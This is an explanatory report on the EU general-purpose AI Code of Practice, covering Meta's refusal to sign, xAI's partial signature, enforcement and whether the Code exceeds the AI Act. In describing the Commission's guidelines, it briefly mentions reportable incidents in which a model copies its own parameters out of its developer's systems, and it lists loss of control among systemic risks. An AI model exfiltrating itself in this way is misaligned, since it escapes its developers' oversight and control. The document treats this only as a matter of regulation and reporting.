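# Meta's refusal, xAI's partial signature and Google's qualified signature of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

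## What is the EU Code of Practice, and what does signing it change?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code. Google did too, while publicly criticising it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, one of three. Meta, which develops the Llama models, announced that it would not sign.

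The AI Act binds Meta exactly as it binds the signatories, and a signatory can still break it. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies and how much attention it can expect from the Commission. It may also affect the size of a fine.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The Act's rules on models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. According to the European Commission's published questions and answers, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for training a model with about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

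A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou qualifies if it makes a model available in the EU as a download, through an API or in its own app.

Article 53 places four duties on every provider (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated version of July 2026). Article 55 adds four more for providers of systemic-risk models, the most advanced class (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*, original wording). The Code has a matching chapter for every duty except one.

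| Duty | Article | Who must do it | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | All providers, with an exemption for open-source models | Transparency |
| Inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits | 53(1)(b) | All providers, with the same exemption | Transparency |
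| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers | Copyright |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | All providers | None (the AI Office supplies a template) |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | 55(1)(a) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |
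| Track and report serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack | 55(1)(d) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Safety and Security |

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, rightsholders can reserve their works against text and data mining, and a provider's copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect those reservations. The training-content summary is separate from the Code. Every provider must publish one, whether or not it signs the Code, using the template of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.

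The open-source exemption covers only the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, publish its parameters and architecture, and, in the Commission's reading, not charge for it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. That limit matters for a company such as Meta, which built much of its reputation in AI on releasing model weights.

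The Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's rule of thumb. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue then that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

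Much of this wording is general. What counts as an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", or as enough mitigation of a systemic risk, is open to argument, and a company that guesses wrong risks a fine. The Code and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), both published in July 2025, reduce this uncertainty. The guidelines came out eight days after the Code and explain how the Commission interprets the law. For example, they count serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that a provider must report, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

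### Who wrote the Code and what is in it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code, which the Commission then published. According to the European Commission, the process started in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts held three rounds of consultation and reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

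The code took longer than the legislators had allowed. Article 56 of the Act, in the original wording that ai-act-law.eu reproduces, required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. The final text came ten weeks later, a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. Companies that wanted to be on the first list of signatories had about three weeks to decide.

A provider can rely on a code only if the authorities have assessed it as adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, therefore had to judge whether the Code properly covers Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page records that they found it adequate.

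The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, where providers record the information required by the first two duties in Article 53. Signatories keep the form themselves. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they hand over the information meant for authorities only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it, and the request must state its legal basis. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to a copyright policy and to documenting how they follow EU copyright law.

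The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, and it is by far the most demanding of the three. According to ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. It must then look for such risks systematically, develop scenarios for each, and decide by stated criteria whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over the model among these risks.

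According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories repeat the risk assessment at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt the framework or their own adherence to it. Possible mitigations include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages. Before a model goes on the market, the company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that sets out the risks it identified and how it analysed them.

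The Commission's position is that none of this goes beyond the Act, which Meta disputes.

### What a signature changes

Under Article 53(4) of the Act and a parallel paragraph in Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The details of both options come mostly from the guidelines.

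The European Commission says that for signatories, it will focus enforcement on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. In practice, this means officials can check whether a company keeps a known list of commitments, instead of working out from scratch whether its own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" for being open about what they do, but the practical benefit of this is harder to pin down.

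Signing may also help a company that later faces a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says that it "may" treat commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. The Act's provision on fines, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, is firmer and says the Commission "shall" take such commitments into account. The Act prevails where the two differ, because the guidelines are not binding. But the Commission could still give the commitments little weight, and neither text specifies the size of any reduction.

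A signatory that keeps every commitment in the Code has a good argument that it complies with the Act, but the Commission remains free to reject that argument, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) correctly said in July. The guidelines explicitly state that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry a presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, the authority starts from the assumption that a company complies and has to show otherwise. The guidelines describe the Code as a temporary tool until those technical standards are ready. Some summaries overstated the Code's legal effect. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note from September, says that providers who sign and comply with the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's duties on models, which wrongly implies that the Code carries a presumption of conformity.

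Signatories also got a period of leniency. If a company had not put all its commitments into practice right after signing, the European Commission would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year and would not reproach it for violating the Act. This added little protection, because the Commission had no power to enforce the model duties against anyone in that year. The AI Office also made a more tangible offer, to work closely with signatories in particular so that their new models could reach the EU market without delay.

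A company that does not sign the Code has to explain more about how it complies. The European Commission's questions and answers on signing describe the consequences with varying firmness. Non-signatories "will have to report" to the AI Office the measures they have taken, and "are expected to explain" how those measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They "may" also receive more requests for information and for access to the model to evaluate it, throughout the model's life. The Commission's reason is that officials know less about what a non-signatory is doing, so they will typically need more detail, including on later changes to the model.

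It is uncertain how much force these expectations have. The Act itself imposes the duty to demonstrate alternative means, so no provider can avoid it. The gap analysis is only the Commission's suggestion for how to do this. A company could try another method and defend it in court, since the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means. The suggestion is awkward for a company that objects to the Code, because following it would require the company to measure itself against the text it declined to sign.

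Developers of systemic-risk models also have to file reports whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the documents that providers submit to the AI Office through the secure platform EU SEND. Signatories of the safety chapter submit their frameworks and model reports, and non-signatories submit reports on how they intend to comply. Non-signatories have more freedom in choosing their measures but must persuade the Commission that those measures are good enough, whereas signatories follow a text that the authorities have already accepted as adequate.

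The Commission has the same formal powers over providers that have signed the code and those that haven't. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Companies that build products on a model can also lodge a complaint against its provider, whether or not that provider has signed.

### Signing in part, and leaving

A company can sign only some chapters of the Code. According to the guidelines, a provider that opts out of any chapter loses the benefit of the Code "in that respect", so the effect of a signature depends on which chapters it covers. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission lists it separately from the full signatories and notes that it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through alternative means. xAI is therefore in the same position as Meta, which refused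 to sign, on those two subjects, but has the same status as Google, which signed, on safety.

The Act's drafters seem to have had a different kind of partial signature in mind from xAI's. The original Article 56 allowed providers of models without systemic risk to limit themselves to the Article 53 duties, which means signing the Code's first two chapters and leaving out the safety chapter. It did not mention companies that sign only the safety chapter and leave out the chapters on duties that apply to every provider. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway. It also lets companies without systemic-risk models sign the safety chapter, provided they specify which of their models they will apply it to.

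There is no deadline for signing the Code, although the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. The Commission confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. A company that withdraws would presumably be in the same position as one that never signed, and would have to report and defend its own measures. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes it will invite signatories to sign the new version.

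### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers that put new models on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The deadline for compliance depends on a model's release date. A company that released one model in June 2025 and its successor that September had two years to make the first comply and no grace period for the second. The European Commission does not require providers to retrain the older models, or make them unlearn anything, where this is impossible for past actions or would be disproportionately burdensome. But providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training-content summary.

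The law still applied during the year without enforcement. Providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 had to notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission said that from August 2026 it would fine any provider not fully compliant by then.

Article 101 of the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to Meta and Google because their turnover exceeds €500 million. Press reports in July 2025 often overstated the maximum. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*, for example, gave it as 7% of global revenue, a figure from a different article of the Act that covers AI practices the EU bans outright, such as social scoring.

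The Commission can impose such a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. It can also do so when a provider ignores a request for information, answers it incorrectly or incompletely, or denies access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. Non-signatories may receive more requests, and each one is another chance to make a mistake that could lead to a fine. Before deciding, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

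### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first group included about 26 companies when the Commission released the list on 1 August 2025. On 17 April 2026, the European Commission's page about the Code listed 28 full signatories and, separately, xAI, which had signed one chapter. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, and the same 21 remained on 9 September.

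The list of signatories shrank from 28 to 21. Eight names were removed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was added. The Commission's page gives no reason for the changes. The timing is equally consistent with some signatories withdrawing because fines were approaching and with a clean-up of the list to remove organisations that do not provide general-purpose models. None of the eight is a major model developer, so the drop is little evidence of how much the companies the Code mainly concerns support it.

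Those companies remained on the September list, which also includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with ServiceNow and WRITER, which sell AI software to businesses, and the Canadian developer Cohere. The best-known European companies on it are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The others are Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and AI Studio Delta.

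Meta is the most conspicuous absence from the list of signatories. The big Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI) are also missing, as are Apple and Nvidia, which both train their own models. Any of these companies that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties as Meta and must also show compliance by alternative means.

A company missing from the Commission's list of signatories may still have signed the code, because the Commission publishes signatures only with the signatory's consent and warns that new ones may take a while to appear. Meta's case is clear because it announced its refusal. It later signed a different EU code, from 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the Commission names it among the prominent signatories. Signing that code does not help demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and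 55.

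## Why did Meta refuse to sign?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta had reviewed the Code carefully before deciding. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), he objected that the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, also quotes him predicting that this "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build businesses on them.

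Kaplan did not cite any article of the Act or commitment in the Code, or name a product that either would harm. Meta's full argument therefore has to be pieced together from its other statements and the legal texts.

### The case against the Code

Kaplan had a point about legal uncertainty, at least on timing. The Commission had planned to publish the Code together with its guidelines on the Act's core concepts and its template for the training-content summary. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI Code of Practice Finalised* (2025) reported on 11 July that the guidelines and template were late. The guidelines appeared on the same Friday as Kaplan's post, when the member states had not yet approved the Code. The Commission was asking companies to commit by 1 August to a text whose basic terms it had only just explained.

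Critics with no sympathy for Meta also found the Code unclear. *Stellungnahme zum Kapitel Copyright der endgültigen Fassung des Praxisleitfadens für KI* (2025), by the Börsenverein, the trade association of German publishers and booksellers, complains of many ambiguities and legal uncertainties in the final text. Lawyers at William Fry, cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, said the Code left key questions unanswered.

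But unclear rules are an odd reason not to sign, since a company that stays out has the same legal duties and no approved text to point to. A stronger version of the objection is that signatories accept a detailed list of measures and get no presumption of conformity in return. A cautious lawyer could conclude that signing gives a company more commitments it could breach while leaving most of its legal risk in place. This is less of a concern because signatories can withdraw at any time.

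The complaint about scope is more fundamental. The European Parliament and the member states passed the AI Act, but thirteen appointed experts drafted the Code. If the experts added duties, signatories would take on obligations that no legislature had approved. Even companies that didn't sign would not escape those duties entirely, because the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's. On this view, the voluntary Code becomes the practical standard for everyone. The argument fails if the Code only spells out what the Act already requires, as the Commission maintains.

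Kaplan presumably based his prediction about frontier models on the delay and cost of the risk report that the safety chapter requires before each release. This requirement could burden Meta more than developers of closed models, because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Meta would therefore have to resolve more questions about risk before release than OpenAI, which can restrict or withdraw a model when it discovers a new risk. But a regulator could argue for stricter checks on open models for the same reason.

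That delay would harm European companies. Many build on Llama because they can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines without paying Meta for each use. If Meta releases a model late in the EU, or not at all, they have to use something else while their American competitors can use the new model.

Meta had already decided to withhold models from the EU, though not because of the Code. In 2024 it said it would not release its multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern then was the use of Europeans' personal data for training, which EU data protection law governs. The episode makes Kaplan's warning more credible as a statement of what Meta might do. It is weaker evidence about the Code's effects, because Meta itself decides whether to release its models in Europe.

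### Meta opposed the Code before it was finished

Kaplan had publicly opposed signing more than five months earlier, when the Code was still in draft. At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, he called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said that it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*).

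The word "Western" probably referred to Chinese competition. DeepSeek had released its open-weight R1 model two weeks before. The Act binds DeepSeek too, but Meta could reasonably doubt that the Commission would find DeepSeek as easy to supervise as Meta.

Eight digital industry associations also criticised the drafts, telling the Commission in early January that the Code would add political or legislative requirements that the Act did not contain. Kaplan repeats this objection about scope in his July post. In TipRanks's transcription, the fullest, he no longer calls the Code unworkable and does not mention open source. He may have thought the final version had improved on those points, or he may just have kept the post short.

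Meta was also lobbying against the Act itself. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register, records a campaign by Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany GmbH. The company asked for a pause in implementing the Act, more time before enforcement, and better alignment with the EU's copyright directive and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It sent its paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of parliament on 23 May and to the economics ministry on 13 June.

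All three dates fall before the Code's publication. Meta therefore wanted to postpone the duties the Code was meant to help companies fulfil, and a clearer or shorter Code would not have met that demand. The wish for delay is the best-documented explanation of the refusal, though Meta may also have had sincere objections to the text.

The lobbying continued after July. On 5 September 2025, Facebook Germany asked the economics ministry to support revising and harmonising the Code, the guidelines and the transparency templates, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). This suggests that Meta could not safely ignore the Code.

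Two documents from 2026 suggest that Meta's demands did not soften. Neither names its author, but Meta is the likely source of both. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the Lobbyregister, calls for pausing the whole Act, explicitly including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. Its file number is two below that of a paper that Facebook Germany lists as its own. According to the second document, a letter in the same register, the Act makes investment in AI training infrastructure in Europe "virtually impossible". The letter also discusses the merits of Meta's AI glasses and the EU's rules on batteries.

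### The companies' letter

Kaplan also pointed to opposition from European industry. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, a group of business leaders published an open letter titled "Stop the Clock" to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and several of her colleagues. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that 46 heads of companies and associations had signed it. More signed later, and the EU AI Champions Initiative, the business coalition that hosts the letter, now lists 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies.

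The signatories asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main obligations for high-risk AI systems (due in August 2026) and general-purpose models (due in August 2025). They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted time to simplify the rules. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* pointed out that they did not reject regulation itself. The Commission turned the request down the next day. According to IAPP, its spokesperson said there would be no pause and no grace period.

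The letter supports part of what Kaplan said. Its signatories feared that EU rules would hold back European AI companies and keep other industries from using AI at scale. But they had not seen the final Code, so they could not have been objecting to its measures. They called the Code "much anticipated" and gave its absence as one reason for delay. Kaplan added the word "over-reach" and used their complaint about the Act's timing and complexity against a document meant to make the Act easier to follow.

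Kaplan also seems to have got some of the names wrong. In the TipRanks transcription, he refers to 44 of Europe's largest businesses, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP". Airbus and BNP Paribas signed, but Bosch, SAP and Siemens are not on the coalition's list or the one RCR Wireless printed in July. Siemens Energy, a separate company, did sign. LatestLY quotes a version of the post that says "over 40" businesses and names none, so Meta may have corrected it.

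The mistake matters less than it might seem, because Kaplan could have accurately cited the heads of Siemens and SAP as critics of the AI Act. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reported that both wanted the law itself revised, and that Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, had refused to sign the letter because its proposed delay did not go far enough.

Mistral AI is a more awkward case for Meta, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter and the company still signed the Code. It had done so by the day of Kaplan's post, according to a Reuters report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also backed the letter and is on the list of signatories to the Code. Both companies wanted the duties postponed but chose to comply through the Code when the Commission refused, so supporting the letter was no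 reason in itself to reject the Code.

### Other interests that could explain the refusal

Meta had several other interests at stake. Kaplan's post mentions none of them, and any link to the decision is inference.

One possible explanation is Llama's status under the Act. Meta markets Llama as open source, but the model probably does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption from the documentation duties. Its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and under the Commission's guidelines, restrictions based on user numbers disqualify a licence. Meta would therefore have to produce documentation that a competitor with a more permissive licence could skip. Kaplan's February complaint about hurdles for open-source models fits this explanation. However, the problem comes from the Act and the guidelines, so refusing to sign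 the Code does not solve it.

Copyright gives Meta a more direct reason to dislike the Code. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise not to bypass technical restrictions on web scraping or collect content from piracy websites. In the week of Kaplan's post, Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, presented internal messages from Meta staff at a US congressional hearing. He said the messages proved that employees knew they were training models on illegally obtained works.

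Meta was fighting copyright claims in the United States and France. In June 2025 a federal judge in California had ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but he stressed that his decision covered only those plaintiffs and the arguments they had made. French publishers and authors had sued the company in Paris in March. If Meta promised in writing to avoid pirated sources, future claimants could use that promise against it, especially if old datasets were still in use. Meta's German lobbying also shows that the company was concerned about copyright, since it asked for the Act to be brought into line with the copyright directive.

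According to Mondaq, the code's copyright chapter dropped an earlier draft's requirement that signatories check whether material in third-party datasets is lawful. Meta needs a copyright policy whether or not it signs the code.

Meta's relations with the Commission were also poor for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2024 the Commission fined it almost €800 million for tying its classified-ads service to Facebook. In April 2025 it fined Meta another €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, because Meta made users either pay or let it combine their data for advertising. Kaplan responded that the Commission was trying to handicap successful American businesses. A company with that view might well hesitate to make more commitments for the Commission to monitor. But refusing is a poor way to limit scrutiny, because it may bring Meta more requests for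 information.

The political climate in Washington may have made refusal more attractive. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that were going after American companies, and he criticised Europe in particular. Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, took over global affairs the same month. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* covered his February attack on the Code alongside the administration's criticism of European rules. Because the White House was openly hostile to EU technology regulation, Meta could expect some protection if the Commission retaliated. No public evidence shows that the administration asked Meta to refuse, or that Meta consulted it.

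Other companies shared each of these interests and still signed the Code. Mistral also releases open-weight models. Anthropic backed the Code while a US court was ordering it to stand trial for downloading pirated books. Google has paid far larger EU fines than Meta, and OpenAI had worked closely with the Trump administration since the administration's first week. A single motive is therefore unlikely to explain Meta's refusal. Meta had all of these interests at once and was already campaigning publicly for the Act to be paused, so signing would have been harder for it to reconcile with its other positions.

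### What Meta still has to do

Meta's duties under the Act depend on when it placed each model on the EU market and on how much computing power it used for training.

| Model | Release | When the duties apply | Above 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | From 2 August 2027 | Yes, about 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | From 2 August 2027, if Meta placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Probably not |
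| Muse Spark | April 2026 | From the day Meta offers it in the EU | Depends on its training compute |

Llama 3.1 405B clearly benefits from the transition period, since Meta released it to European users more than a year before the duties began. It is also presumed to carry systemic risk, so Meta will have to meet the safety duties for it as well as the basic ones by August 2027. The same deadline applies to the smaller and older Llama models, but Meta has only the basic duties for those below the systemic-risk threshold.

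Llama 4 is harder to classify. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens. Meta reported 17 billion active parameters for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. This gives roughly 4 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2 × 10^24 for Maverick, both well under the threshold. However, Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Behemoth, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to produce them.

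It is also debatable whether Llama 4 was on the EU market in time. Its licence does not give companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models, but it allows Europeans to use products that contain them. If such a product reached EU users before August 2025, Meta can argue that the transition covers Llama 4. If Meta first offers the model in the EU after that, it has to comply from the day it does so.

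Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, eight months too late to qualify for the transition period. If Meta offers the model in the EU, it must have at least a copyright policy and a training-content summary from the first day. It must also meet the safety duties if the model's training compute exceeded the threshold.

If Meta got any of this wrong, the Act would allow a fine of up to 3% of its annual revenue, or about $4.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion.

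## Does the Code demand more than the AI Act?

The Code demands more than the AI Act in a few places. Most of it repeats duties already in the Act or turns a vague duty into steps that a company can follow. But some measures have no clear basis in Article 53 or 55, including a complaints procedure for rightsholders, outside testing by default and regular reports to the AI Office. These measures give some support to the charge of over-reach, which Meta made against the whole Code, xAI mainly against the copyright chapter and Google against particular provisions. They are far from enough to support the claim by Meta's Joel Kaplan that the Code goes "far beyond" the Act.

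EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the Code: three on transparency, five on copyright and 32 on safety and security. The table sorts the measures that matter most to the dispute.

| Subject | In the Act | In the Code | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Annexes XI and XII list the contents | A form with largely the same contents | Restatement |
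| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | The same, and officials may request only what they strictly need | Restatement |
| Copyright opt-outs | Identify and comply with them | Follow robots.txt and other agreed protocols | Specification |
| Piracy sites | Have a policy to comply with copyright law | Do not crawl sites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers | Specification |
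| Infringing outputs | Have a policy to comply with copyright law | Build in safeguards and prohibit infringing uses | Specification, but contested |
| Rightsholders' complaints | No provision in Article 53 | Contact point and complaints procedure | Arguable addition |
| Risk framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Written framework with risk tiers | Specification, apart from some contents |
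| Outside evaluators | Test the model, internally or externally | External tests by default | Arguable addition |
| Model reports | Provide documentation on request | Report by the release date, then update | Arguable addition |
| Security | "Adequate" protection | A defined attacker and a list of safeguards | Specification |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Specification, apart from cybersecurity breaches |

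Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so the legislators expected that a code might contain more. An addition is therefore not automatically improper, though companies can still object that legislators never enacted it.

### Copyright

Article 53 requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". The policy can therefore include anything that copyright law already requires of an AI developer, but courts have only begun to work out what that is.

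The European Commission's final copyright chapter commits signatories not to crawl websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. This commitment has a good legal basis. The 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works for text and data mining only if they have lawful access to them, and a company that copies from a known pirate site will struggle to show that it does. A developer could reply that neither the directive nor the Act requires a blocklist, and that a listed site may also carry lawful material, but it would lose little by skipping those sites.

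The promise covers only crawling, so a company could download a ready-made collection of pirated books without breaching this measure, although ordinary copyright law would still apply. It is also limited to sites that a court or authority has already found to infringe copyright. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen objected to the same limit in the March 2025 draft because there are many pirate sites and court cases are slow.

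To respect copyright opt-outs, signatories must use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The best argument against this requirement is that robots.txt is an imperfect sign of what a copyright owner wants. Signatories must obey it even though the operator may not own the works on the site and may be blocking crawlers just to save server capacity. But Article 53 explicitly requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Since a developer can't ask millions of website operators what they meant, a widely used signal that machines can read is an obvious place to start.

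Signatories also commit to follow protocols other than robots.txt if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically sound, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it is unsettled which signals count beyond robots.txt, so signatories are promising to follow some rules that do not exist yet. Refusing to sign doesn't reduce the number of signals a company must respect, because the copyright directive allows rightsholders to opt out in any appropriate manner.

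The Code became stricter on these points late in the process. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the March draft required only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy domains and "best efforts" to follow opt-out protocols other than robots.txt. Freshfields, another firm, says the final version replaced such language with unqualified commitments and "significantly raises the bar for compliance". A company that had reluctantly accepted the draft had reason to be annoyed. Legally, though, the change brought the Code closer to the Act, because Article 53 requires a policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, with no best-efforts qualifier.

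A better argument that the Code demands more than the Act concerns territory. An American developer may do all its crawling and training in the United States, where EU copyright law would not normally apply. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, says that the developer's copyright policy must cover such training if the model later reaches the EU market. The Code's drafters followed this recital, the only guidance the legislators gave. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this question as unsettled too. If the Court of Justice rejected the recital's reading, the Code's crawling rules would go further than the Act for any company that trains outside the EU.

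It is less clear whether the Code's measure on outputs goes beyond the Act. Signatories must include "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. A company can argue that Article 53 is about how developers collect training data, since opt-outs are its only example and outputs often come from products that other companies build and control. The Commission can answer that the article refers to copyright law as a whole, which also restricts reproduction.

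A Munich court strengthened the Commission's side in November 2025. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, it held that memorised song lyrics are infringing copies when a model reproduces them. The first-instance decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it makes safeguards against memorised output look like a normal part of complying with copyright law. The Code's requirement that developers ban infringing uses in their terms is easier to question, since it concerns users' conduct rather than the developer's own compliance.

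The complaints procedure is the clearest addition in the copyright chapter. Signatories must name a contact point and let rightsholders complain electronically when they think the company has broken its copyright commitments. Article 89 of the Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about its developer, but it does not give rightsholders the same right. This suggests that the legislators considered complaints against developers and did not have a procedure for rightsholders in mind. A copyright policy arguably means little if the people it protects cannot report a breach. That is a good reason to have the procedure, but only weak support for the view that Article 53 requires it. The burden is modest, because signatories may disregard complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier one.

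Companies have more reason to complain about how little legal protection they get for following the copyright chapter. According to the European Commission's text, following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright", so a signatory that keeps all five of the chapter's commitments can still lose a copyright case against a publisher.

### Safety and security

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and does not mention a written framework. Recital 114 lists risk-management policies and governance processes as examples of how to meet that duty. A company could hardly show that it manages risk systematically without writing its method down, so the Code's requirement for the framework itself is a reasonable way to specify the duty.

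Parts of the Code go further than the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture", and the chapter suggests anonymous staff surveys as one possible indicator of this. Only a broad reading of "assess and mitigate" in the Act would cover either requirement.

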